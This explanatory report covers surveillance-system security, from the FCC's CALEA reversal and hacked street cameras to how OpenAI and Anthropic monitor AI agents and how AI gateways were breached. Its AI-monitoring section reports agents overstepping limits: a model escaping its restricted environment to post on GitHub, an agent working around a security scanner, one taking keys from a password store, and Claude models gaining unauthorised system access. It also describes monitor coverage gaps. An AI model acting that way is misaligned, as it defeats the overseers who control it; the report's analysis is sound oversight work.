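On 20 November 2025, under new leadership, the FCC voted 2–1 to rescind the ruling and drop the proposed rules. In its order, the FCC said that it can enforce CALEA only through rules it has adopted, and that direct enforcement of the statute is up to the courts. It also interpreted section 105 much more narrowly, as covering a carrier's switching premises rather than its entire network, and took "interception" to mean capturing communications in transit, not stealing stored data.

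This narrower reading would cover an intruder who activated a wiretap inside a carrier's switch, but probably not one who entered through an office network and copied a stored list of targets, which may be what a foreign intelligence service wants most. The FCC pointed to other laws, including state laws on customer data and federal rules that make publicly traded companies disclose serious cyber incidents, and did not say that carriers could neglect these records.

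The FCC's practical objections are less convincing. It said the ruling did not address the nature of the threat, but it wrote in the same order that Salt Typhoon relied on publicly known flaws, which the ruling had required carriers to fix. The FCC had a stronger case when it complained that the ruling did not specify which weaknesses to fix first and held large and small carriers to the same standard. It also complained that the previous leadership had given the public no chance to comment, but it then withdrew the proposed rules, on which the public could have commented.

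The FCC is relying on voluntary commitments in place of the ruling. Carriers have agreed to fix flaws faster, review who has access to what, search for intruders more actively and share information about threats. Many of these measures resemble those in the ruling, so the disagreement is mainly about whether anyone can compel a carrier to take them. In USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), the three trade associations said the decision would preserve "the agility they need" to deal with changing threats. Information-sharing seems to have helped. According to the associations, some carriers' early reports to federal agencies let those agencies guide other carriers in removing the hackers.

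Commissioner Anna Gomez countered that voluntary cooperation is not enough against state-sponsored hackers and that CALEA does let the FCC set some security requirements, according to GRC Report's *FCC Backs Away from Earlier Cybersecurity Mandate*. Senator Wyden has similarly complained that the FCC never used its power under the 1994 law to make carriers secure their systems against outsiders. He proposed the Secure American Communications Act, a bill on carrier security, but it did not advance, according to Malwarebytes' *Hackers may have breached FBI wiretap network via supply chain*.

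The January 2025 ruling would not have covered the FBI's own system, because CALEA's security duties fall on carriers. It might have applied to the internet provider whose infrastructure the intruder used, depending on the type of company. After the breach, the Justice Department told Congress that it was setting up a working group on cyber resilience and incident response.

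## How have camera networks been turned against their owners?

Phone companies and police forces run wiretap systems, but anybody can buy a security camera. The world has about 1.2 billion internet-connected cameras, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers use cameras to track troops, military targets in Israel, Ukraine*. Kang and Mednick cite estimates that the number of security cameras has tripled in ten years. Hackers can use a hijacked wiretap to learn whom somebody talks to, and a hijacked camera to see where that person parks or whether a missile hit the right building.

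### Years of warnings in Tehran

Iran installed Tehran's cameras in response to a series of protests, the latest of which came in January 2026 and ended in a crackdown that killed many thousands of people. The cameras also help enforce the dress code by using face recognition in the subway to pick out women not wearing the compulsory headscarf.

Iranians had known for years that outsiders could get into these systems. In 2021 an exile group leaked footage of abuses in Tehran's Evin prison. The next year another group said it had hacked more than 5,000 cameras around the city, and it posted gigabytes of footage and internal data on Telegram. Iran found out about these breaches because both groups wanted publicity, whereas a foreign intelligence service would have kept quiet.

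During the twelve-day war of June 2025, Israel bombed a meeting of Iran's Supreme National Security Council and injured President Masoud Pezeshkian. Iranian lawmakers and an Israeli documentary said that Israel had used Tehran's cameras to locate the meeting. In September, Mahmoud Nabavian, deputy chairman of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, told Iranian media that "all the cameras at our intersections are in the hands of Israel."

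Kang and Mednick attribute Iran's failure to solve the problem partly to sanctions, which make it hard to buy current hardware and software. Iranian organisations often rely instead on older systems, Chinese-made electronics and pirated copies of Windows. The government could have switched the cameras off, but it would have lost its view of the streets just as the January protests began. Conor Healy, research director at the surveillance publication IPVM, told Kang and Mednick that the systems authoritarian states build to protect their rule may make their leaders "most visible to the people trying to kill them".

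After Khamenei's death, Russia's security services temporarily switched off a surveillance system that protects Vladimir Putin and other senior officials, checked it, and tried to isolate it from the internet as far as they could. JasAlash.kz's *Хаменеи өлтірілгеннен кейін Ресейде Путинді қорғайтын бақылау жүйесі уақытша өшірілген* (2026) attributes this account to a Financial Times report based on two sources.

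How the intruders got into Tehran's cameras is not public. The security researcher Matt Brown suspects the cameras were on a private network, according to Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran*. Such networks are hard to enter, but their designers often assume no attacker will get in, so they put little protection on the cameras inside. If Brown is right, Iran relied on a single barrier, but he did not claim to have examined the Iranian system.

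### What the cameras contributed to the killing of Khamenei

Khamenei died in an Israeli air strike on his compound near Pasteur Street in Tehran on 28 February 2026. Within days, the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier and was sending the encrypted images to servers in Tel Aviv and southern Israel. The Irish Times also ran the account, as *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026).

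One of them said that a particular camera had a useful angle, which showed where the bodyguards and drivers of senior officials liked to park their own cars. Algorithms added details to files on these guards, including their addresses, hours, routes to work and the officials they usually protected. Intelligence officers call the result a "pattern of life". The guards were presumably worth watching because their movements revealed those of the officials.

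Kang and Mednick reported much the same story for the Associated Press three weeks later. Their two anonymous sources were an intelligence official with knowledge of the operation and a person briefed on it. Both described the camera with the useful angle, but only the person briefed said that Israel had hacked almost all the traffic cameras and moved the data to Israeli servers. Neither news organisation says whether its sources also spoke to the other, so the two reports may not have four independent sources. The Israeli prime minister's office did not respond to the Associated Press.

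The sources themselves described the cameras as one of "hundreds" of streams of intelligence. Israel had also penetrated Tehran's mobile phone networks. On the day of the strike it disrupted parts of about a dozen phone towers near the compound so that Khamenei's guards could not receive a warning.

The decisive information seems to have been that Khamenei would be meeting senior officials on Saturday morning. One of the Financial Times' sources said the hacked cameras and phone networks showed that the meeting was on schedule and officials were on their way. But both sources said the Americans had something more concrete, a human source. The CIA declined to comment. *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* (Berman, 2026) notes that the New York Times also credited the CIA with learning about the gathering.

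Khamenei's habits also mattered. According to The Irish Times, he had two bunkers that Israel's bombs could not reach, and one person interviewed thought it unusual that he was not in either.

Amit Assa, a former official of Israel's domestic security service, makes the best case for the cameras' importance. He told Kang and Mednick that seeing a person's face on a screen helps commanders decide whether to strike. Israeli military doctrine requires two senior officers, working separately, to confirm where a target is and who is with him, and live pictures would help them do that. So the cameras probably helped Israel learn the guards' routines and check who had arrived, but nobody has shown that the strike would have failed without them.

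### Other wartime hijackings

Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used each other's cameras. *養雞場攝影機監控軍隊動向？* (吳, 2026) describes one case from a Wall Street Journal investigation. In late 2022, Team OneFist, an international group of pro-Ukrainian hackers, took control of a camera on a high-rise building in Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. The group watched Russian helicopters and ships and noticed a previously unknown air base, which allowed Ukrainian forces to attack aircraft and air defences there.

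Ukraine's security service says Russian hackers took over webcams in residential parts of Kyiv in 2024 to look for targets and make missile strikes more accurate. A Ukrainian official had reported similar attempts near missile targets the year before.

CISA's *Russian GRU Cyber Actors Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Tech Companies* (May 2025) announced a joint warning by US and allied agencies about a Russian military intelligence unit that was spying on companies involved in delivering aid to Ukraine. The agencies thought this campaign was probably connected to the unit's attempts to hack cameras in Ukraine and neighbouring NATO countries. 吳 adds that the agencies analysed more than 10,000 of the targeted cameras, some of them in Romania and Poland, and believed the unit might be using cameras at border crossings, railway stations and military sites to track the aid shipments.

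Iran followed Hamas's 2023 example during the war of June 2025. Yossi Karadi, the head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, said Iran had used parking and road cameras to track prominent Israelis for possible attacks, according to The Jerusalem Post. Iranian operatives also got into a street camera overlooking the Weizmann Institute of Science shortly before an Iranian missile hit it.

Iran may have used the camera to aim the missile, or only to see the damage afterwards. Seeing the damage is valuable when a government censors the news. The Irish Times reports that Iran hacked cameras in Jerusalem during the same war to get live views of damage that Israel had kept off the air. In 2026 several Gulf monarchies banned residents from filming Iranian strikes, and the United Arab Emirates arrested dozens of people for sharing videos. These bans don't stop an enemy from watching through street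 cameras it can already access.

Most of these accounts come from governments at war, which have reason to publicise an enemy's spying and keep quiet about their own. Check Point Research's analysis of the hackers' activity provides some outside evidence. One period of activity it found was on 14 January 2026, when Iran feared a US or Israeli attack and had temporarily closed its airspace. Check Point suggests that a rise in camera hacking from servers already linked to Iran could warn of a coming attack.

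The hacking has also continued between wars. Hackers broke into more than 250 cameras in Israel between April 2025 and April 2026, some near strategic sites, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Выявлен взлом сотен камер наблюдения возле стратегических объектов* (2026).

One of the hijacked cameras overlooked a chicken coop in northern Israel. Its owner noticed that the language settings had changed to Arabic and called the National Cyber Directorate, which found that the intruders could see Israeli security forces near the Lebanese border. The directorate helped the farmer secure the camera and then pointed it in another direction. Turning the camera may have been the more reliable measure, because it would keep the forces out of view even if somebody hacked the camera again.

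Cameras can also give an intruder a way into the rest of the owner's network. In March 2026 Karadi said that the directorate had blocked 50 attempts on cameras that could have led to wider intrusions. Cameras are better evidence that monitoring creates new entry points than the Salt Typhoon breaches are, because each camera is a small computer that its owner connects to the network and often forgets about.

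### A cartel in Mexico City

A criminal group has also reportedly used a city's cameras. The case appears in *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025), a report by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General on how well the FBI protects its own people from surveillance.

In 2018, while the FBI was working on the case of the drug cartel leader known as El Chapo, someone connected to the cartel told an FBI agent that the cartel had hired a hacker. The hacker had watched people going in and out of the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out several of interest, including the FBI's assistant legal attaché, a senior official posted there. The hacker then used the attaché's phone number to obtain call records and the phone's location.

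The FBI said that the city's cameras also helped the hacker track the attaché's movements and work out who was meeting the attaché. The agent on the case said the cartel used the information to intimidate and, in some instances, kill potential sources and cooperating witnesses.

The phone data and the cameras would have been more useful together. The attaché's phone could show that he had spent an hour in a certain café, but a source who had left their phone at home would not appear in the call records. A camera could still show the source's face.

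Several parts of this account are hard to check. The account of the hacker's work on the phone comes from one person connected to the cartel, and the report of the killings comes from the agent. The audit does not give the number of victims or explain whether the hacker broke into the camera system or had help from someone who worked with it. Still, the FBI ranked the general danger among its top organisational risks after the inspector general warned in December 2022 that the bureau's response was "disjointed and inconsistent". In June 2025 the inspector general still considered the bureau's efforts to identify its weaknesses inadequate.

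### How AI makes stolen footage more valuable

The group that said it had hacked 5,000 cameras in Tehran would have had access to 120,000 hours of new video a day. Watching all of it at normal speed would take 15,000 people working eight-hour shifts. For most of the history of video surveillance, the labour required meant that someone who broke into a large camera network could watch a few places closely but could not easily find one person in a city.

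AI removes much of the labour of searching camera footage. Experts told Kang and Mednick that software can now search many feeds for a face, a vehicle or a keyword and return results almost at once, work that once took teams of analysts weeks or months. Schneier told them that after the cameras were hacked, people used to have to do "the real work of figuring out where the person was". According to InternetUA's *Хакери перетворюють звичайні веб-камери на інструмент військової розвідки* (2026), algorithms can also find patterns in large amounts of video without people constantly reviewing it.

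Old recordings also become more useful as an intruder learns whom to look for. An intruder who learns today that a certain driver works for a minister can search last year's footage for the driver's car, if the camera owner has kept the footage. Deleting footage sooner would limit this, unless the intruder has been copying the feeds all along, as Israel reportedly did in Tehran.

Intruders can sometimes get the owner's analysis as well as the video. Cameras used to send their video to a data centre to be analysed, but many now contain chips that do the analysis and send out the results with the video. Scientific American reports that some send a digital representation of each face, which lets a computer identify people even when the picture is grainy. Brown took apart a licence plate reader and found that it broadcast each passing car's plate, make and model along with the video. Brown then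 found more than 150 such readers openly sending this data to the internet, although they were supposed to be on private networks. Similarly, someone who broke into a system that recognises women without headscarves might receive the matches as well as the pictures.

It is less clear how much AI contributed to the operation in Tehran. The Financial Times text in The Irish Times mentions "complex algorithms" but does not use the term "AI". It says that Israel had largely automated the tracking of individuals and had analysed billions of data points using social network analysis, a mathematical method for identifying the important people in a group from their connections. Berman, summarising the same report for The Times of Israel, wrote that Israel had used "AI tools and algorithms". The Associated Press's anonymous source spoke only of algorithms, and the agency's remarks about AI come from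 experts discussing camera hacking in general.

The claim that AI searched the Tehran footage is a plausible inference, since no intelligence service could watch nearly all of a large city's traffic cameras by eye for years. But the one camera the sources single out was pointed at a place where guards parked, and a few analysts could have watched that without AI. The Mexico City hacker had only one official to follow and may not have needed AI either.

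### One account and 150,000 cameras

Verkada, a Californian company, sells cameras that customers manage through its cloud service. By 2024 it had more than 26,000 customers, including offices, warehouses, shops, schools and hospitals, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Penalizes Cloud-Based Physical Security Company for Data Security and CAN-SPAM Violations* (2024).

In March 2021 an intruder got into a customer support account at Verkada that had administrator privileges. A flaw in the support server then let the intruder gain wider privileges, according to the security company Duo. Support staff need some access to customers' systems to help them, but here the access extended to customers who had not asked for help.

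The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) says the intruder had access to more than 150,000 live cameras, some of which showed patients in psychiatric hospitals and women's health clinics, as well as to audio recordings, street addresses and the passwords to customers' wireless networks. Verkada replied that it had no evidence of access beyond some of the cameras belonging to 97 customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verkada Facing Penalty After Hackers Viewed Sensitive Video Footage*. Both statements can be true, because the FTC counted every camera the intruder could have opened, while Verkada counted only those it had evidence someone did open.

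In an earlier breach, someone took over one of Verkada's servers, and the company did not notice until Amazon's cloud security staff spotted it two weeks later. Verkada then hired consultants to assess its security but, according to the Justice Department, did not fix the gaps they found.

In 2024 the government filed a complaint against Verkada and a proposed settlement, which needed a judge's approval. The complaint said that the company had advertised "best-in-class data security tools" while failing to require strong passwords, encrypt customers' data adequately or control access to its network. The settlement required a full security programme with outside audits. It also included a $2.95 million penalty for marketing emails that broke the law on spam, but no fine for the breach itself, whereas Vodafone Greece was fined for its breach.

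Stronger passwords do not stop authorised users from misusing a camera network. The American company Flock runs a large network of cameras that record licence plates and other details of passing vehicles for police forces and other customers. Miller (2026) reports in *Flock Cameras Track More Than Your License Plate, And They're Spreading Fast* that privacy and security problems with the cameras have alarmed residents and activists. A police officer could use a network like this to track a former partner without hacking anything, and the search would look like any other unless somebody checked whether it was part of an actual investigation.

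A thief could also take a camera off its pole. The theft should expose only the recordings and passwords on the device, but if one of those passwords opened the company's cloud service, the stolen camera could be as dangerous as Verkada's support account.

### Millions of neglected cameras

In 2019 Paul Marrapese, a security engineer in California, found that he could easily hack millions of cameras from his home office, and he has warned about the problem ever since. He told Kang and Mednick that a 2026 scan found nearly three million unprotected camera feeds across almost every country, including nearly 2,000 in Iran. That is about twenty times the number of cameras exposed at Verkada. It is only about one in 400 of the world's connected cameras, but the scan did not look for cameras with guessable passwords or old software, which would add to the total.

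These feeds were exposed even though there was no central service to break into. The cameras belong to households, shops and farms that mostly have no connection to each other. This separation did not protect them, because their owners had made the same mistakes of never setting a password or never installing an update. Attackers can search for such mistakes automatically, so it makes little difference how many owners the cameras have.

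Shared software adds to the problem, as it did with Hikvision and Dahua. The flaws Marrapese found affected dozens of brands, but a small number of Chinese manufacturers had built the devices. Many of these cameras regularly report to central servers so their owners can find them from a phone. Some vendors use one customer's camera to relay another customer's connection, which can expose the second customer's video and password to anyone watching the first camera's traffic. Scientific American reports that each camera also has an identifier that neither its owner nor an update can change.

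A company like Verkada can repair its cloud service once for everybody, but with scattered cameras, each owner has to act and may have little reason to. The farmer's hijacked camera, for example, endangered soldiers near the border but not the farmer's chickens. Israel's National Cyber Directorate said in March 2026 that it had warned hundreds of camera owners whom Iran had targeted, and urged the public to change passwords and update software. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called this kind of effort "whack-a-mole".

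Scattered, neglected cameras have one advantage for the people they watch, which is that most of them show nothing an army or a cartel would want. Whether many weak systems are safer than one strong system therefore depends partly on what the attacker is looking for. Tehran's cameras had the disadvantages of both. The government had put them across the whole city for its own purposes, so they covered the places that mattered, and it struggled to get the up-to-date equipment and software that would have made them harder to hack.

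## What does the monitoring of AI systems collect, and who holds it?

A street camera records a person's car and face, while an AI monitor can record their unfinished work and the reasoning and commands of the AI agent doing it. AI companies run these monitors on both the agents their own staff use and the traffic of paying customers.

### One task, from prompt to intervention

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government research body that tests advanced models. Its *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can prevent harm by detecting worrying behaviour and triggering automated safeguards or human review.

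Suppose an engineer at an online shop asks an AI agent to find out why some refunds fail and fix the problem. The agent works out a plan in writing, then makes a series of "tool calls", which are requests to other programs to open a file, search a database or run a command. Finally, it proposes a change to the shop's code. The table shows the monitoring around this task. It combines measures that OpenAI and Anthropic use in different systems, so a single product may not have all of them.

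| Step | What goes on record | Who or what can read it | What the monitor may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The request and any attached code | Real-time filters and the employer's logging tools | Block the request or pass it to an older model |
| Visible reasoning | The agent's written plan and doubts | The AI monitor | Flag a plan that departs from the request |
| Tool calls | Each command and its result | The AI monitor | Block a command before it runs |
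| Output | The proposed fix and the agent's account of its work | The engineer, real-time filters and the AI monitor | Block the answer |
| Automated review | A category and a severity rating | The provider's safety systems | Raise an alert |
| Alert | The suspicious session and the reason for the flag | Security staff or the engineer | Pause the session |
| Human review | The fact that somebody opened the session | A small group of approved staff | Keep the session paused until somebody decides |
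| Intervention | The pause, block or shutdown | Security staff and the engineer | End the task |

The results of tool calls can be more sensitive than anything the engineer typed. If the agent opens the refund records to look for the fault, customers' names and payments may go into the log, even if the engineer never mentioned a customer.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI monitors now commonly review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) acknowledged that the written reasoning was never a complete record. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out any reasoning.

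The engineer's employer may keep its own copy of all this. *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains*, part of a security guide from the US research organisation RAND, lists more than a dozen commercial products for doing so, from companies such as Datadog, IBM and Microsoft. An outside supplier, separate from both the AI developer and the employer, could therefore hold some of the records too.

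### How OpenAI and Anthropic watch their own agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described a system that had been monitoring its employees' coding agents for about five months. AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, an article written with AI assistance, summarises how it worked. OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 Thinking model, set to its highest level of reasoning, read the complete record of each session, including every message, chain of thought, tool call and result. Within 30 minutes after a session ended, it assigned a category and a severity level, and it alerted OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams to possible problems.

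The monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 of them, fewer than one in 10,000, set off alerts of moderate severity and went to people for review. Many of those came from deliberate tests, and none reached the highest level. Because people had to look at so few sessions, limits on staff access can protect most of the records from a curious employee. Those limits don't protect the records from an intruder who takes over the monitor's access, since the monitor reads nearly everything.

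AiNews reports that the monitor caught every case employees had reported, and others they had missed. OpenAI could not say with confidence how much the monitor overlooked. Less than 0.1% of the agents' traffic fell outside its coverage, though at this scale that could still mean thousands of sessions.

This monitor reviewed sessions only after they had ended, so it could not stop an agent partway through a harmful task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a monitor that can. The company had let some staff use a model designed to work alone for very long periods, then suspended it after it got past restrictions on what it could reach. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on the company's internal Slack, but the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment and published the results on GitHub,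 a public site for sharing code.

The new monitor follows the whole session as it develops. If the agent seems to be bypassing a limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. The person who decides therefore understands the task but also wants it finished.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI designed and graded the test itself and gave no detection rate.

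OpenAI also monitors agents that its customers run. *GPT-6 Astra*, an OpenAI guide for software developers, says the company's systems "asynchronously monitor for misalignment and trigger alerts when necessary". Asynchronous monitoring does not delay the agent's work.

Anthropic has monitored its own agents more selectively. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's assessment of its own risks, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring covered all the reasoning and answers from common agent programs, but only 5% of another category of traffic that involved tools. It also covered 25% of the "impactful" tool calls by common coding agents and the prompts that led to them.

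If the monitor samples 25% of tool calls at random, it has a 94% chance of reading at least one of any ten calls an agent makes. But the company may still store the calls that the monitor doesn't read.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) said on 31 August that the company had extended this after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its advanced agents. The company had also built a faster monitor for tests of its models' hacking skills, after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during such tests. If a model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

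For ordinary customers, real-time filters check Claude's inputs and outputs for prohibited hacking. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, some questions about hacking, biology and chemistry go to an older model instead. Anthropic told customers that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions.

People who review a monitor's warnings can also make mistakes. Anthropic admits its reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training exercises as false alarms, which left the exercises in use for too long.

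### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Many businesses have arranged zero data retention, which means that an AI provider does not keep their prompts and responses after processing them. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this by default for its most capable models, Mythos and Fable. Only approved partners can use the Mythos models. The Fable models are the same models with extra safeguards for general release. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that the company now requires a 30-day retention window on every platform that offers these models, meaning that prompts and outputs are kept for 30 days before deletion.

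The rule made no difference to individual subscribers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. The newly stored records come from organisations that had arranged for Anthropic not to keep theirs. Forrester notes that the rule overrode these organisations' existing agreements.

Automated systems review the stored records for signs of harm. Anthropic says that none of its staff can read them by default. If the software flags a conversation, one of a small group of approved reviewers may open it. A log that reviewers cannot alter or suppress records each access. After 30 days the software deletes the records, unless it has flagged them or the law requires the company to keep them. Eligible organisations can also hold their own encryption keys, called customer-managed keys, without which the provider's staff cannot read the stored records. All of these descriptions come from Anthropic.

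Anthropic holds the records when a customer gets Claude directly from Anthropic, but they stay with Amazon or Google when the customer uses Amazon's Bedrock service or Google's cloud. A direct customer can also accept retention in one workspace and keep zero data retention in its others, as long as those use only older models. A law firm could therefore keep its most confidential cases out of the stored records by giving up the best models for that work.

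A large exception currently lets eligible organisations use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal business applications, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Some companies that build products on Claude may be able to offer the same terms to their business customers. Anthropic describes the exception as a temporary step towards a system that lets customers keep the monitoring records in their own cloud accounts, and it can withdraw the exception at any time. The real-time filters still apply, and the exception does not cover the Mythos models.

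Anthropic has not said how many customers use the exception. If many do, the company holds fewer sensitive records than the rule suggests, but it also has less data to search for patterns of misuse.

### The case for pooling records

Anthropic makes the strongest case for its rule in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The most sophisticated misuse can consist of many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. A monitor that discards each exchange immediately after checking it cannot compare it with later ones. The company's examples elsewhere include spying by governments, extortion with stolen data, and people who send hundreds of versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work.

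In an invented example, ten accounts with no obvious connection each send three requests over ten days, all concerning the same small hospital. Requests from different accounts include summarizing the hospital's annual report, alphabetizing a list of its suppliers, and helping with a polite payment reminder. The rest are for similar office work. A monitor that rates each request from 0 to 100 for suspicion, and stops anything above 80, might give every one of these a 5. Reviewing each account separately would hardly help, because its three requests would still look routine. Together, the thirty requests might be preparation for sending the hospital fake invoices.

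Suppose that in a normal ten-day period, questions about this hospital come from no more than one account. Questions from ten accounts would then stand out, especially if somebody had opened all the accounts in the same week. But the monitor can count the accounts only while the records exist. If a different account is active each day and the provider deletes records after three days, the monitor can count only about three of the accounts at a time. If the provider keeps records for 30 days, the monitor can count all ten.

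Ten students with the same assignment could produce the same pattern, so the count justifies a closer look but not a ban. A reviewer will probably need to read the requests, which is a reason to store their text as well as the number of accounts.

Stolen credentials create a similar problem. Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers. Requests made with them arrive under a real customer's name, so the monitor may need data on that customer's normal behavior to detect a change.

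This is a good argument for keeping some records for some time, but it does not show that 30 days is the right period. In its explanations of the rule, Anthropic does not say how many cases it would have missed without the stored records.

OpenAI gives a more concrete example of why a monitor should look at sequences. One of its agents tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked the first attempt, the agent found a way around it. OpenAI says the case shows how each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. However, to catch this agent, a monitor would need only the record of that agent's session, and only until the session ended. The example does not show that a provider needs to compare different customers' traffic.

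OpenAI seems to accept that some patterns span several interactions. It is testing a system that would look for them without giving the company access to customers' prompts or responses, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic therefore differ less over whether to connect records of separate interactions than over who has to hold those records in the meantime.

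### What a pooled store would contain

Source code would probably make up a large part of any pooled store, because programming is a common use of AI agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic calls the method "privacy-preserving", so its researchers may not have read anybody's code, but software must have been able to read the sessions.

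The store would also contain business secrets. Customers told Anthropic that strict rules govern who may see some of the material they handle, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports. A thief who broke into a provider's store could get papers from the law firms on both sides of a lawsuit, rather than just one firm's cases.

Security findings might be the most immediately useful to a thief. The financial technology company FIS has tested Anthropic's most advanced models against its own systems. The record of such a test could describe weaknesses that the company has not yet fixed. Agents' records may also contain working passwords and keys. AiNews describes an OpenAI agent that had trouble connecting to Slack and took access keys from the computer's password store. A monitor that records the result of every tool call could capture those keys.

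If the provider kept its consumer and business records together, they would also include personal conversations. People ask chatbots about their health, debts and marriages, and an intruder could use these conversations for blackmail. They may also be easier to link to a name than a phone number in a wiretap record, because people often describe their own lives in them.

Finally, an intruder might find the monitor's own rules and alerts, which would show what it flags and which accounts it has already flagged. A spy whose account was missing from the alerts could carry on with more confidence, like one whose phone number was missing from the FBI's records. Anthropic's rule allows it to keep flagged conversations beyond the 30-day window, so the oldest records in the store, apart from material the law requires the company to keep, would be the flagged ones.

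## Have AI monitoring systems been breached so far?

No outsiders are publicly known to have taken over an AI developer's central safety monitor. The known breaches involve more ordinary systems that record how people use AI or carry their requests. The most serious ones involve LiteLLM, a popular AI gateway, which is a program that routes an organisation's requests to AI models and often holds its access keys, logs and filters.

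| Case | Exposed material | Scale | Role of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek database, January 2025 | Chats and secret keys | Over a million log entries | The log itself was open |
| ChatGPT preservation order, May 2025 | Chats that OpenAI would have deleted | Most consumer accounts | The logs were the object of a legal demand |
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Names and email addresses of OpenAI customers | No published number | Incidental: the supplier analysed website visits |
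| LiteLLM filter logs, March 2026 | Access keys | Unknown | The filter's logging caused the leak |
| Malicious LiteLLM releases, March 2026 | Passwords and keys on machines that installed them | 47,000 to 119,000 downloads | A security scanner was the route |
| LiteLLM flaws, May and June 2026 | Potentially the gateway's database and keys | Unknown | The gateway was the target |
| Malicious LiteLLM release, October 2026 | Passwords and keys, including those in gateways' databases | Unknown | The gateway was the carrier and a target |

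### An open log and a careless supplier

In January 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it. Nobody has established whether an attacker had found it first.

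These seem to have been operating logs, which engineers use to keep a service running, and nothing suggests that they supplied data to a safety monitor. The chats would be just as useful to a thief whatever the company's reason for keeping them.

The Mixpanel breach is less directly related to AI monitoring. OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to study how developers used the website where they manage access to its models. In November 2025 an intruder copied some of Mixpanel's data. OpenAI said the data included developers' names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no chats, passwords or access keys. It stopped using Mixpanel and warned customers to expect fraudulent emails.

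Mixpanel tracked visitors to a website, so the theft is weak evidence about the security of AI monitors. It is better evidence that suppliers can be a security weakness, because the intruder obtained OpenAI's customer data without entering OpenAI's systems.

### A court order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. On 13 May 2025, a magistrate judge in that case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might contain evidence. OpenAI normally erased chats within 30 days after users deleted them, but the order required it to keep them for most consumer accounts.

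OpenAI objected, and its duty to keep new logs ended that September. The court later ordered the company to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

The order required OpenAI to keep logs indefinitely instead of for 30 days, even though the users affected had no part in the lawsuit. Nobody broke into anything, and preserving a record does not necessarily mean showing it to anyone. Customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve.

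### What an AI gateway brings together

LiteLLM is open-source software that many organisations run on their own computers. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*, they use it to manage keys and costs in one place and to switch between AI companies without rewriting their programs.

Without a gateway, a firm with 300 employees that buys models from four AI companies might end up with copies of the companies' keys on dozens of laptops. A gateway would keep the four keys and give each employee a limited key that the firm could cancel, so a laptop thief would get less. But an intruder who took over the gateway could use all four companies' models at the firm's expense. If the gateway also kept full logs and ran the firm's filters, the intruder could read what all 300 employees had asked and switch off the checks that stop customer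 data from leaving the firm.

One part of a monitoring system can also leak secrets into another. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (18 March 2026) describes a fault in how the gateway logged the results of its filters. If an organisation's custom filter returned the whole request it was checking instead of a short verdict, the gateway could copy the request into its logs, including the access key that came with it. Administrators with access to the spending logs could then read the key, as could anybody with access to the separate system that collected technical records.

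The fault did not let outsiders into the gateway, and it affected only organisations whose filters behaved in this way. LiteLLM rated it high severity but could not say how long it had lasted, and reported no misuse of the keys. The case is small but unusually clear, because the monitoring itself created the exposure. Firms often let fewer people handle keys than read logs, and putting the keys in the logs weakened that sensible precaution.

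LiteLLM advised users to upgrade to version 1.82.3 or later and replace any keys that might have leaked. Six days later, two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, appeared.

### A security scanner as the way in

The attack began with Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. Many projects run it inside the automated systems that build and publish their releases. Those systems hold passwords and keys, so a hijacked scanner becomes what the security company Trend Micro called "a credential harvesting platform with legitimate access to secrets".

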